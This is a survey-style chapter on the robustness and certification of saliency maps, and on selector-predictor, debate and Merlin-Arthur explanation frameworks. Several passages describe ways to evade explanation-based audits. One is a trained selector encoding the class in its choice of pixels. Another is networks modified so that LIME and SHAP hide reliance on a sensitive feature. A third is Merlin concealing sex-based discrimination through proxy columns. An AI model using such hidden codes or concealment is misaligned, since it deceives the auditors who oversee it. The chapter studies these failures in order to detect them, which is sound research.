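Ghorbani and colleagues add that both maps may be correct, because a slightly different image can have different slopes. Suppose the score is the larger of two pixel values, p = 0.50 and q = 0.49. The slope is 1 for p and 0 for q. Brightening q by 0.02 swaps the slopes, although the score only rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient is correct for both images, but selecting only one pixel doesn't show that the two pixels are almost equally good evidence.

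Scores that come from removing pixels change less abruptly. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive upper bounds on how much these scores can change. In occlusion, for example, each score is the difference between two outputs. If the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two pictures, then moving the picture by a distance d changes each of the two outputs by at most L × d, and the score by at most 2 × L × d.

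Limiting how much the scores can change does not keep the ranking the same, though. In the example, occlusion with a black baseline gives p a score of 0.01 and q a score of 0 before the change, and the reverse after it. Each score changes by only 0.01, but the top pixel changes from p to q.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* notes that developers can modify the network itself so that LIME and SHAP no longer reveal its reliance on a sensitive feature.

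### Shifts of a pixel or two

*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) argues that top-k intersection drops even when the selected pixels shift too little to matter. It proposes counting a pixel as shared if it lies within w rows and w columns of a pixel in the other selection. With w = 1, the block that moved by one column scores 1 instead of 0.5, and the block that moved by two columns scores 0.5 instead of 0.

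Deliberately perturbing one flower photograph reduced the intersection between the old and new selections of 1,000 pixels to only 0.14. With w = 2, 40% of the new pixels lay near an old one, and 62% of the old pixels lay near a new one. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), a tolerance of one pixel raised the average from about 0.4 to above 0.9. Much of the apparent fragility on these two datasets therefore came from selected pixels shifting to a neighbouring position.

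Tolerance also raises the value for unrelated maps. With w = 3, each selected pixel covers a window of 49 pixels, so 1,000 scattered pixels cover most of an ImageNet photograph. Two random selections would then score about 0.6. After random noise, Integrated Gradients on an ImageNet network scored 0.71 with this tolerance and 0.26 without it. The first figure looks reassuring but may be only a little better than chance. (Chance is lower for selections that form clusters, because their windows overlap.)

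Kamath and colleagues also propose a different selection rule, which repeatedly takes the highest-scoring pixel still available and blocks the pixels around it. This spreads the selection over several parts of an object, so a small change is less likely to replace the whole set. In the flower photograph, the strict intersection rose from 0.14 to 0.22. With w = 2, the share of new pixels near an old one rose from 0.40 to 0.95, but choosing pixels at random in a picture of that size would already give about 0.8.

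They also asked people to compare maps of flower pictures before and after a change, and reported that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with the strict one. Their way of counting favours this result, because an answer counted for the strict measure only if the person preferred the original map. It counted for the tolerant measure if the person saw no difference, found the maps different but both relevant to the picture, or preferred the changed map.

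Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead question which pictures should be compared. In one of their examples, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel value made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. It is reasonable for a map to change when the predicted class changes. They therefore compare a picture only with nearby pictures whose logit for the predicted class differs from its own by at most δ.

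This only partly separates the method's fragility from the network's. Ghorbani and colleagues had already required the label to stay the same, and the large δ that Kiourti and colleagues use in their experiments adds little to that requirement. A small δ would not fully separate the two either, because in the example with p and q, the score changes by only 0.01 while the whole slope moves from one pixel to the other.

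### Different methods, different pixels

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) apply the same count to two methods and a single input. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey about tabular data, participants either chose between explanations arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or had no way to choose.

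For photographs and the network ResNet-18, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top superpixels on average. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their orderings were unrelated. This difference may not be due to the superpixels, because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to masked copies of the picture and should therefore give similar results. Agreement is also easier when there are few superpixels. With five superpixels and k = 4, any two selections share at least three.

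The results for tabular data suggest why Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad differ. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was weak. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that most disagreement comes from such differences in how methods measure an effect, not from some explanations being worse than others.

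*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a baseline and the other settings that define what they measure. Integrated Gradients is unstable if its rankings change between repeated runs with identical settings, but if its rankings differ from SHAP's, both methods may be right about different quantities. The argument is sound, but it does not help a user who has two similar-looking heat maps and no label for the quantity each one shows.

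Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares ways of replacing pixels for a network that detects floods in satellite radar images, and warns that black can be a poor way to represent missing information. Calm water looks dark in such images, so a blacked-out patch may look like a flood. The paper also points out that methods can agree closely and all be wrong. For instance, every rule that multiplies by the pixel's value will score a black ball as unimportant, even if the classifier relies on it.

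Disagreement between methods also affects claims about which network has the steadier maps. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the final stage of training, on 2,430 X-rays that all three classified correctly both times. They selected the pixels above 20% of each map's maximum, then divided the number of pixels in both selections by the number in either. For selections of equal size, a top-k intersection of 0.5 corresponds to 0.33 on this scale. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both variants of Grad-CAM.

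| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. For X-rays showing COVID-19, InceptionV3's stability score is 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks swap places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a reversal of the ranking. ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, and its Grad-CAM++ maps also became much more concentrated during fine-tuning. The score is low when a smaller selection lies inside a larger one, even if both have the same centre. The results still support the paper's main recommendation to report stability for each combination of network and method.

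*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks that perform almost equally well and treats low overlap between their top pixels as evidence that they base their decisions on different features. The paper repeats the comparison with Integrated Gradients and LRP and with cut-offs from 5% to 25%, a sensible precaution because the overlap can depend heavily on the method.

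### Certifying single pixels

All these experiments try a limited number of changes, and one that nobody tried might still move the selection. A certificate covers every change up to a stated size. Earlier certificates gave one guarantee for the whole image, such as a minimum top-k intersection. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately, and their procedure works with any saliency method:

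1. Cut the map to its top K%, giving those pixels a 1 and all others a 0.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image, compute a new map and cut it in the same way. Repeat this many times.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it gets a 1 in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it gets a 0 in more than a share τ. Otherwise, give no verdict.
4. Read off the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), the size of change that the certificate covers.

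Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. For τ = 0.75 it is 0.674, so with σ = 0.15 the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

The formula works because changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the image moves by a distance d, a share p of the copies cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). A pixel that has the same status in a share of 0.75 of the copies keeps it in at least 0.63 at a distance of 0.05 and at least just over 0.50 at a distance of 0.10. Within the radius, the pixel therefore keeps the same status in a majority of noisy copies.

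The guarantee applies to this majority vote, and the map of the clean photograph may select other pixels. The guarantee also covers only tiny changes, with distance measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the 150,528 values of a photograph run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 lets every value change by about 0.00026, which is less than a tenth of one brightness level. The random changes made by Ghorbani and colleagues have a distance of about 12.

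A stricter τ gives a larger radius but requires more noisy copies. With τ = 0.95 the radius would be about 0.25, but Anani and colleagues could then certify almost no pixels for any method. They used 100 copies and required 99.9% confidence, so even if a pixel had the same status in all 100, they could conclude only that the true share was above 0.93.

The researchers applied the procedure to 12 saliency methods on five ImageNet networks: four convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence. For maps computed at the input layer, which score the pixels directly, the certified share of pixels was close to zero for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. RISE had the highest share and LRP the second highest, though they did not test LRP on the transformer.

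RISE's selection is probably stable partly because the method averages outputs over 6,000 masks, each made from a grid of only 6 × 6 cells. The averaging cancels noise, and the coarse grid gives neighbouring pixels similar scores, so the selection consists of large regions that change only at their edges. Testing 100 noisy copies of one photograph with 6,000 masks each requires 600,000 forward passes.

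All methods had more certified pixels when Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them, as Grad-CAM does. The low figures at the input layer also reflect the strength of the noise. Its standard deviation of 0.15 is about 38 brightness levels, which is easily visible, so a pixel that fails the test may still be stable under changes too small to see.

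### Stable pixels that are wrong

Stability is useful evidence only alongside a test of whether the selector picks the right pixels. A selector that always returned the top left corner of the image would pass any stability test, even though those pixels explain nothing about the label.

In Anani and colleagues' results, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had very high certified shares at the last layer of the convolutional networks because their maps were nearly constant grid patterns. To test whether methods highlighted the right place, the researchers joined four photographs of different classes into one picture and counted how many of the pixels certified as important lay in the photograph of the right class. These two methods did about as well as chance. In the example pictures, the procedure certified every pixel in their maps as unimportant, and such pixels count towards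 the certified share even though none is selected.

The plain gradient had the opposite problem at the input layer. Few of its pixels were certified, but those that were lay in the right photograph more often than those of the other methods that use a backward pass. RISE and LRP did well on both measures, and with K = 10% almost all their important pixels were in the right photograph. Removing those pixels also lowered the classifier's confidence faster than removing the pixels certified for other methods.

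Even this combination misses some errors. The uninformative wall pixel in the moth example has the same slope for every picture, so noise never changes its rank, and it would pass both a stability test and a removal test.

### Training for steadier maps

Another remedy for abrupt changes in a network's gradient is to train the network so that its gradient changes more gradually. Adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to mislead the network, seems to have this effect. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, trace the effect to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. When the boundary is smooth, the gradient at an image points more directly at the nearest part of the boundary and so describes what would change the label. On ImageNet, the average distance between the gradient at the image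 and the gradient at the nearby boundary was 8.48 for a standard network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for adversarially trained ones. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller gradients of adversarially trained networks.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the originals. This should dampen abrupt changes that would otherwise reach the gradient.

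Their mathematical argument uses a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w·x) × w. Between two images x and x′ it changes by at most

(largest curvature of H) × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

so less curvature means a steadier gradient. However, the gradient in this model always points along w. Unless it is zero, its ranking by absolute value is the same for every image, however strongly H curves. The bound therefore limits how much the scores change but says little about top-k selection.

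Bhusal and colleagues trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The "instability" columns below give the change in the gradient map relative to the change in the logits, so lower is better.

| Training | Fashion MNIST: accuracy | instability | CIFAR-10: accuracy | instability | ImageNette: accuracy | instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.9% | 11.03 | 90.9% | 2.33 | 96.3% | 2.74 |
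| Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 80.5% | 2.55 | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 11.77 | 80.8% | 2.54 | 66.6% | 2.77 |

Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps from before and after adding noise more similar. Smoothing increased this similarity further. But adversarial training also worsened the instability figure on all three datasets. Smoothing reversed most of this effect on two of them and almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

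The worse figures may partly come from dividing the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose adversarial training halves the change in the map from 4 to 2 and cuts the change in the logits from 2 to 0.5. The ratio then doubles from 2 to 4, even though the map is steadier. For someone who only wants the same pixels to be selected after a little noise, the similarity of the maps is more relevant than the ratio.

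Smoothing lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on two datasets and by 30 on ImageNette. Faithfulness, measured with ROAD, mostly stayed level or improved. On ImageNette, the gradient's score rose from 0.13 to 0.19. But Song and colleagues found that blurring a map usually improves its ROAD result, so these scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem.

In one study, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classification at an average of 2.02 out of 5 with standard training, 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with added smoothing. When they compared the maps directly, 58% found those from the smoothed network the easiest to understand. The students did not have to predict the networks' behaviour, so the ratings show that these maps are more convincing but not whether they are more useful. The maps also led students to place more trust in networks that make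 more mistakes.

Bhusal and colleagues tested only gradient methods and convolutional networks, and they caution that adversarial training may behave differently at larger scale. Kamath and colleagues' results for ResNet50 on the full ImageNet dataset support that caution. With random noise, adversarial training raised the top-k intersection from 0.10 to 0.24 for LRP and from 0.29 to 0.56 for DeepLIFT. It lowered the intersection for the other four methods, including from 0.38 to 0.17 for the plain gradient and from 0.26 to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients.

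## Frameworks that pass selected pixels to a second model

A saliency map marks some pixels, but the classifier still receives the whole image. Several frameworks instead use two models. A selector receives the full image and passes on some of its pixels, and a second model predicts the class from those pixels alone. However, because the selector has access to the full image, its choice of pixels can itself reveal the class.

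### Selectors trained together with a predictor

L2X, the method from *Learning to Explain*, uses a neural network to pick k features for each input. Chen and colleagues train this selector together with a predictor network to maximise the average of

log q(y | x_S)

Here x_S is the selected part of the input, y is the original classifier's output, and q is the probability the predictor assigns to y. INVASE (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2018) also trains a selector alongside a predictor but doesn't fix k. It penalizes each selected feature instead, so it can select more pixels for a difficult image than for an easy one. After training, both selectors need only one forward pass per image.

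When the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector can learn to signal the class through its choice of pixel. In the moth example, the wall pixel is 2 or 4, and the wing pixel is 1 higher for a pale moth and 1 lower for a dark one. Suppose the selector may pass on only one pixel. If it always passes on the wing pixel, the predictor is right 75% of the time, because a value of 3 fits either kind of moth and it has to guess. But if the selector passes on the wall pixel for every pale moth and the wing pixel for every dark one, the predictor can be right every time by using only which pixel it received and ignoring the brightness.

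The training objective does not discourage such codes, and larger images make more of them possible. A single selected pixel in a 224 × 224 photograph can be in any of 50,176 positions, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes 50 positions of its own. Sufficient subset training, in which one network both selects and classifies, has the same weakness.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proposed a remedy called REAL-X in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). As *From Pixels to Perception* describes it, REAL-X trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs and then freezes it. The random masks are unrelated to the class, so the predictor can learn only from the values it receives. In the moth example, it learns that a wall pixel of either brightness leaves the odds at 50:50. The selector then gains nothing by using the code and does best by passing the wing to the predictor.

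A saliency method could replace the trained selector. It is not trained to help the predictor, so the two cannot learn to encode the class in the choice of pixels. Its masks may still reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues found, but training the predictor on random masks would keep it from learning to use that information.

A person may learn very little even from a selection that encodes nothing. *From Pixels to Perception* demonstrates this with masks of evenly spaced pixels. A network that received half the pixels of each ImageNet photograph through such a mask reached 70.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for full photographs. On a ten-class set of COCO photographs, accuracy was 86.8% with 40% of the pixels and 89.4% with all of them. The paper reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels, but it enlarges those pictures from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224. Each original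 pixel then covers 49 new ones, so a fifth of the new pixels still include nearly every original value.

The paper's own method, P2P, therefore selects superpixels. A trained network scores every pixel. P2P then averages the scores within each of about 100 superpixels and keeps or blacks out each superpixel as a whole. For each image, it raises the permitted area step by step until the predictor's confidence reaches a set level, such as 99%. On the COCO photographs, P2P kept about 40% of the image on average and reached 89.5% accuracy, with 47% of the selected area on the labelled object. REAL-X reached 84.0% accuracy, with 33% of its selected area on the object, compared with 25% for a random selection.

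*From Pixels to Perception* suggests that REAL-X does worse because its frozen predictor cannot adapt to the selector's masks. But freezing the predictor also protects REAL-X against masks that encode the class. P2P trains both networks together, so its choice of regions could still encode the class. This is unlikely to be all the regions convey, since they overlap with the object, but it could be part of it. Averaging a saliency map over superpixels would avoid joint training, but it would rank the regions by their effect on a classifier other than the predictor.

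Dimming pixels instead of removing them hardly restricts the second model. COMET (2025) multiplies each pixel by a mask value between 0 and 1. Its predictor reached 88.4% on the COCO photographs with the learned masks and 88.0% with the masks inverted.

### Two debaters and a judge

Another safeguard is to add a second selector that chooses pixels to support a wrong answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. They tried this on handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network as the judge.

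Two players see the digit, and one must argue for the true label while the other argues for a false one. They take turns revealing non-zero pixels, whose values they cannot misstate, until the judge has four or six. The player whose label gets the higher logit from the judge wins. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen non-zero pixels and then froze it. As in REAL-X, this prevents the judge from learning a code in which the choice of pixels signals the label. A tree search, rather than a trained network, chooses each player's move by trying 10,000 continuations and running the judge on the resulting pixels.

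| How the pixels are chosen | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random; the judge picks among ten digits | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By debate; the judge picks among ten digits | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By debate; the liar commits to one false label first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, the share of correct decisions rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, even though the liar chose half of the pixels. Part of this rise occurs because the judge compares only two labels in the last row. In the middle row, the judge considers all ten, and any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar. The gain there is 15 points instead of 29.5. Comparing two labels is still harder than it sounds, because the liar wins an image if any of the nine false labels succeeds.

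The honest player also knows the true digit, so the 88.9% figure measures how often a player can defend a known label against attack, not a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled pictures.

The honest player could choose pixels from a saliency ranking, but a ranking fixed in advance cannot account for the opponent's moves. The search evaluates each pixel together with those already revealed, as SIS does.

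The liar succeeded mostly with the digits 8 and 9, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that players may reveal only non-zero pixels. An honest player could refute "8" by pointing to a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the rule forbids revealing black pixels.

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses debate to explain an existing classifier. Two trained agents argue for and against the classifier's label, using learned internal features instead of pixels, and may disagree about whether a feature supports the label. The debate relies on a surrogate that imitates the classifier, so, as with LIME, it explains the classifier only as far as the imitation is accurate.

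### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Debate offers no guarantee that the revealed pixels are informative. Wäldchen and colleagues designed their Merlin-Arthur classifiers to provide one. The names come from a protocol in complexity theory, in which a verifier called Arthur checks evidence from a powerful but untrusted prover called Merlin. The classifier has three parts:

- Merlin selects up to k pixels that should lead to the right class.
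- Morgana selects up to k pixels of the same image that should lead to a wrong class.
- Arthur classifies one selection at a time, without information about who sent it, and may answer "Don't know".

Suppose Arthur receives pixels from a picture of a 4 and gives a probability of 0.2 to "4", 0.3 to "2" and 0.5 to "Don't know". If Merlin sent them, the loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, because only the right answer counts. If Morgana sent them, the loss is −ln(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.36, because "Don't know" also counts as a success. Training adjusts Arthur to reduce

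(1 − γ) × Merlin's loss + γ × Morgana's loss

while Merlin tries to lower the first loss and Morgana to raise the second. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to make sure that Morgana rarely succeeds.

The code in the moth example fails against Morgana. If Arthur answers "pale" whenever he receives the wall pixel, Morgana sends the wall pixel of every dark moth, and Arthur is wrong each time. To avoid errors, Arthur must name a class only for wing values of 1 and 5, and answer "Don't know" to a wing value of 3 or any wall pixel. Merlin then succeeds for half the moths, and Morgana never succeeds. The wall pixel no longer counts as evidence, although it passes removal and stability tests. With k = 2, Merlin can send both pixels, and Arthur recognises every moth. The guarantee therefore applies to the selected set as a whole, which may contain a pixel that is uninformative on its own.

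The digit experiments select pixels with either an optimiser that runs 200 steps for each image or a trained U-Net, a network originally designed for segmentation. Both give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the program keeps the k pixels with the highest values. A saliency method could also play Merlin, because the theory sets no conditions on how Merlin selects. If its ranking were poor, Merlin would often fail to convince Arthur. Morgana should still be a strong optimiser, since a weak opponent would make Arthur look more reliable than it is.

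### From two error rates to a guarantee

The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that a random image containing the selected part has the same class. Measuring it directly would require many images with identical values at the selected positions, but large photographs rarely share more than a few pixels. A generative model can fill in the missing parts, but it can also hide errors. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. If the selection contains only the ship, the generative model adds water, and the classifier still answers correctly.

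They instead rely on two rates that anyone can measure on test images. *Completeness* is the share of images for which Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels. *Soundness* is the share for which Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong class. Write ε_c and ε_s for the corresponding error rates, each taken from the class where it is higher. Then

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

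B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The *relative success rate* α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on images that contain one of Merlin's convincing selections. The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ describes how unevenly selections are spread over the images of the two classes.

The case in which all three constants are 1 is easy to count out. Suppose there are 100 images in each class and both error rates are 0.05. The selections with which Merlin succeeds for class A occur in at least 95 images of class A. They occur in at most 5 images of class B, because Morgana could use them there. Of the images that contain such a selection, at most 5% therefore belong to the wrong class. The proof also treats Merlin's failures, up to 5% of images, as having no precision at all:

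1 − 0.05 − 0.05 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90

For two classes of equal size, this means a selection carries, on average, at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. Single selections can be much worse, since an average precision of 0.90 guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 for only half the images.

The count treats Merlin's selections as a group, but the guarantee is about individual ones. With κ = 6, the 5 images of class B weigh as much as 30:

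1 − 0.05 − 0.30 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 0.71

The guaranteed information falls to 0.13 bits.

### Fish, fruit and the need for κ

Wäldchen and colleagues show why the correction is necessary with an artificial set of 14 images.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six images | one fish each, all different | one fruit each, all different |
| One image | all six fruits | all six fish |

Each fish occurs in one image of class A and one of class B, so its precision is 0.5, no better than guessing. Yet Merlin can send a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur can answer accordingly. This strategy fails only for the two crowded images, so both error rates are 1/7. With κ = 1, the formula would give a precision of at least 0.71, which is false.

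The set of all fish determines κ. In class B, an image with any fish has every fish, so a particular fish is present with probability 1. In class A, the probability is 1/6. The ratio is 6, and no other group of features gives a higher one, so κ = 6. This lowers the bound to 0.36, which is below the true precision of 0.5. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the error rates would be only 1%, but the precision would still be 0.5.

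A separate theorem avoids κ by assuming a perfect Morgana and leaving out the images on which Arthur fails. Among the remaining images, Merlin's selection completely determines the class. To see why, suppose that two of them, x and y, have different classes and that x contains Merlin's selection for y. Morgana could then send that selection for x, and Arthur would name the wrong class, so x would already have been left out. In the example, the 12 images with a single fish or fruit remain. A perfect Morgana is feasible for small tables, where choosing 7 of 14 columns gives only 3,432 possibilities, but not for images.

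Debate has a different loophole. In a chain of two-pixel images, (3, 2), (3, 4), (5, 4), (5, 6) and so on, classes alternate and neighbours share a pixel value, so no single value is informative except at the ends of the chain. The judge can still classify every image correctly by picking the one with the larger sum among those that fit the revealed pixels, provided the honest player reveals the smaller pixel. For (5, 4), the honest player reveals the 4, which fits (3, 4) and (5, 4), and the judge picks (5, 4). The liar can reveal the 4 or the 5, but neither changes the result. Arthur can't use this rule because it sees one selection at a time. If Morgana sent only the 5, Arthur would pick (5, 6), which has the other class.

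Nobody knows κ for a real image dataset. It cannot exceed the number of possible selections in one image, which is about 10²³⁶ if any subset of a 784-pixel digit is allowed. If the selection must be a rectangle of fixed size, the limit is still about 784, roughly one for each position. With κ at 784 and ε_c at 0.05, guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 would require a soundness error below about 1 in 16,000. A test set of two MNIST digits has only about 2,000 images, too few to confirm an error rate that low.

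*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) offers some reassurance by proving that a large κ is hard to exploit. It considers a Merlin and an Arthur that cooperate to use uninformative selections, which must occur in few images of the wrong class to keep soundness high. A fast method for finding such selections would also solve the NP-hard problem of finding the densest group of k points in any graph. Under a further conjecture, no fast method can even guarantee coming within a factor much smaller than m^(1/8) of the most uninformative choice, where m is the number of possible selections.

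For a million selections, that factor is only about 5.6, so some loss of precision remains possible. Wäldchen also notes that the theorem concerns the worst case, as do the hardness theorems for smallest sufficient sets. A further obstacle to deception is that a strategy learned on training images would also have to work on new ones.

The constant α can also fail. Wäldchen and colleagues construct images of one class with only k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same k pixels among many others. Merlin shows the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for the second, so Arthur can recognise the first class by the sum and the second by the count. Arthur is always right, yet the k pixels are equally common in both classes. Morgana could exploit this only by finding k pixels that add up to s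 in an image of the second class, which is another NP-hard problem, so the measured soundness would look excellent.

### Tests on digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues trained Merlin-Arthur classifiers on MNIST to tell 2 from 4 and 6 from 9. Small selections of pixels recur in several MNIST images, so they could compare the bound with the actual precision. In one example, all 13 images that shared the selected part of a 4 were 4s, and in another, all 16 images that shared the selected part of a 2 were 2s.

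The measured average precision was always above the bound. The two were close for large masks, but the bound was far lower for very small masks, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits. The researchers see these results as evidence for their assumption that κ is not very large and α is not very small. However, the bound is so low for small masks that the test could hardly have found a violation there.

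They also compared training with and without Morgana on the digits 1 to 5. Without Morgana, the error rate stayed low even when the masks were so small that the selected pixels contained little information about the digit, which shows that Merlin and Arthur were using a code. With Morgana, the error rate rose as the masks shrank, and the selected pixels remained informative.

Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to test whether Merlin could hide the use of a protected attribute. They trained Arthur to accept only men and let Merlin send one column of each person's record. They added a penalty of weight β whenever Merlin sent the column "sex".

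| Training | Penalty β | What Merlin sends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Morgana | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | discrimination succeeds and stays hidden |
| With Morgana | 3.5 | sex | discrimination succeeds but is visible |
| With Morgana | 10 | other columns | accuracy falls to 45%, near chance |

For this experiment, the researchers had removed the columns "marital status" and "relationship". When they included both columns and set β to 10, Merlin avoided "sex" and still reached 71%, mostly by sending "relationship". This result is consistent with the theory, because "relationship" has values such as "husband" that are informative about sex, but someone still has to decide whether using that column is acceptable.

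Ordinary scoring rules failed a similar test. A standard network predicted sex perfectly when it had access to the "sex" column. Without the column, its accuracy was at most 75%. The researchers then trained new networks to give "sex" a low score under one of six rules, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and gradient times input. These networks were more than 98% accurate, yet none of the rules strongly highlighted "sex". Someone who relied on the top-ranked column would have missed the discrimination. A removal test would probably have revealed it, since no network came close to 98% accuracy without the column. The result counts more against trusting scores alone than against examining a finished network.

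### Limits of the Merlin-Arthur guarantee

The theorems cover two classes and assume that every image has one definite class. They apply to a classifier trained for this game, not to an existing network that someone wants to explain. In the digit experiments, Merlin also uses the true class, as the honest debater does. Completeness then measures how often Arthur can confirm a known label, and a user with an unlabelled picture would have to get the label from another source.

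The error rates are estimates, so the formula of Wäldchen and colleagues adds a margin to each. For 2,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.3 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee in the first calculation from 0.90 to about 0.83.

Precision also depends on the dataset. If nearly all pictures of boats show water and few other pictures do, water is an informative selection by this definition, although it would mislead in the real world. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an odd selection can reveal this kind of bias in the data.

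They suggest that regulators could require such classifiers for hiring decisions. An auditor would test soundness with a separate Morgana and then inspect Merlin's selections for protected attributes. This works only if the auditor's Morgana searches at least as well as the company's Merlin, which the auditor cannot check directly.

### From pixels to concepts

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for moving the game away from pixels. Training three models with opposing aims is difficult when the selectors choose among tens of thousands of pixels, and people find the resulting masks hard to interpret.

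The framework first turns the image into a list of concept scores. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to score how well the image matches each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin passes 32 of these scores to Arthur, which predicts the class from them. All three players are small trained networks. Merlin does not receive the true class when the system is in use, so completeness is ordinary accuracy. For CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of artificial scenes with simple objects, a different extractor describes the objects, and Merlin passes on 12 of 64 entries.

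The table compares the concept game with the same game on pixels. In COCOLogic, the classes are logical combinations of objects in real photographs.

| Dataset | ResNet on full images | Pixels: completeness | Pixels: soundness | Concepts: completeness | Concepts: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.87% | 96.59% | 99.99% | 98.92% | 100.00% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71% | 97.61% | 99.88% | 97.89% | 100.00% |
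| CIFAR-100 | 81.45% | 15.27% | 96.31% | 83.32% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.01% | 35.06% | 99.65% | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.80% | 42.57% | 97.70% | 75.42% | 97.87% |

The pixel game works on the simple scenes but fails on photographs. Its soundness stays high on photographs, but this means little because an Arthur that always answered "Don't know" would have a soundness of 100%. Training on pixels took about 1.3 days for CIFAR-100 and 3 days for ImageNet, compared with 20 minutes and 5 hours on concepts.

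The comparison favours concepts partly because the pixel version could pass on only 32 of 1,024 pixels (about 3%) on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of 50,176 (about 2%) on ImageNet. The concept version also benefits from what CLIP learned from its captioned pictures. A network that received all 10,000 concept scores reached 85.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.07% on ImageNet. Restricting Arthur to 32 scores and training against Morgana therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet.

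Morgana is as necessary here as on pixels. When Turan and colleagues set γ, the weight on Morgana's loss, to 0, completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. Even a small weight restored soundness while barely reducing completeness.

Merlin's explanations are lists of words. For "cowboy hat", it most often selected "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". Such a list is easier to read than a scatter of pixels, but it doesn't show where in the photograph the evidence lies, because each score comes from the whole image. CLIP is also a large network that nobody can interpret directly. A saliency method could show which pixels raise the score for "fedora", but the result would be subject to all the uncertainties of such methods.

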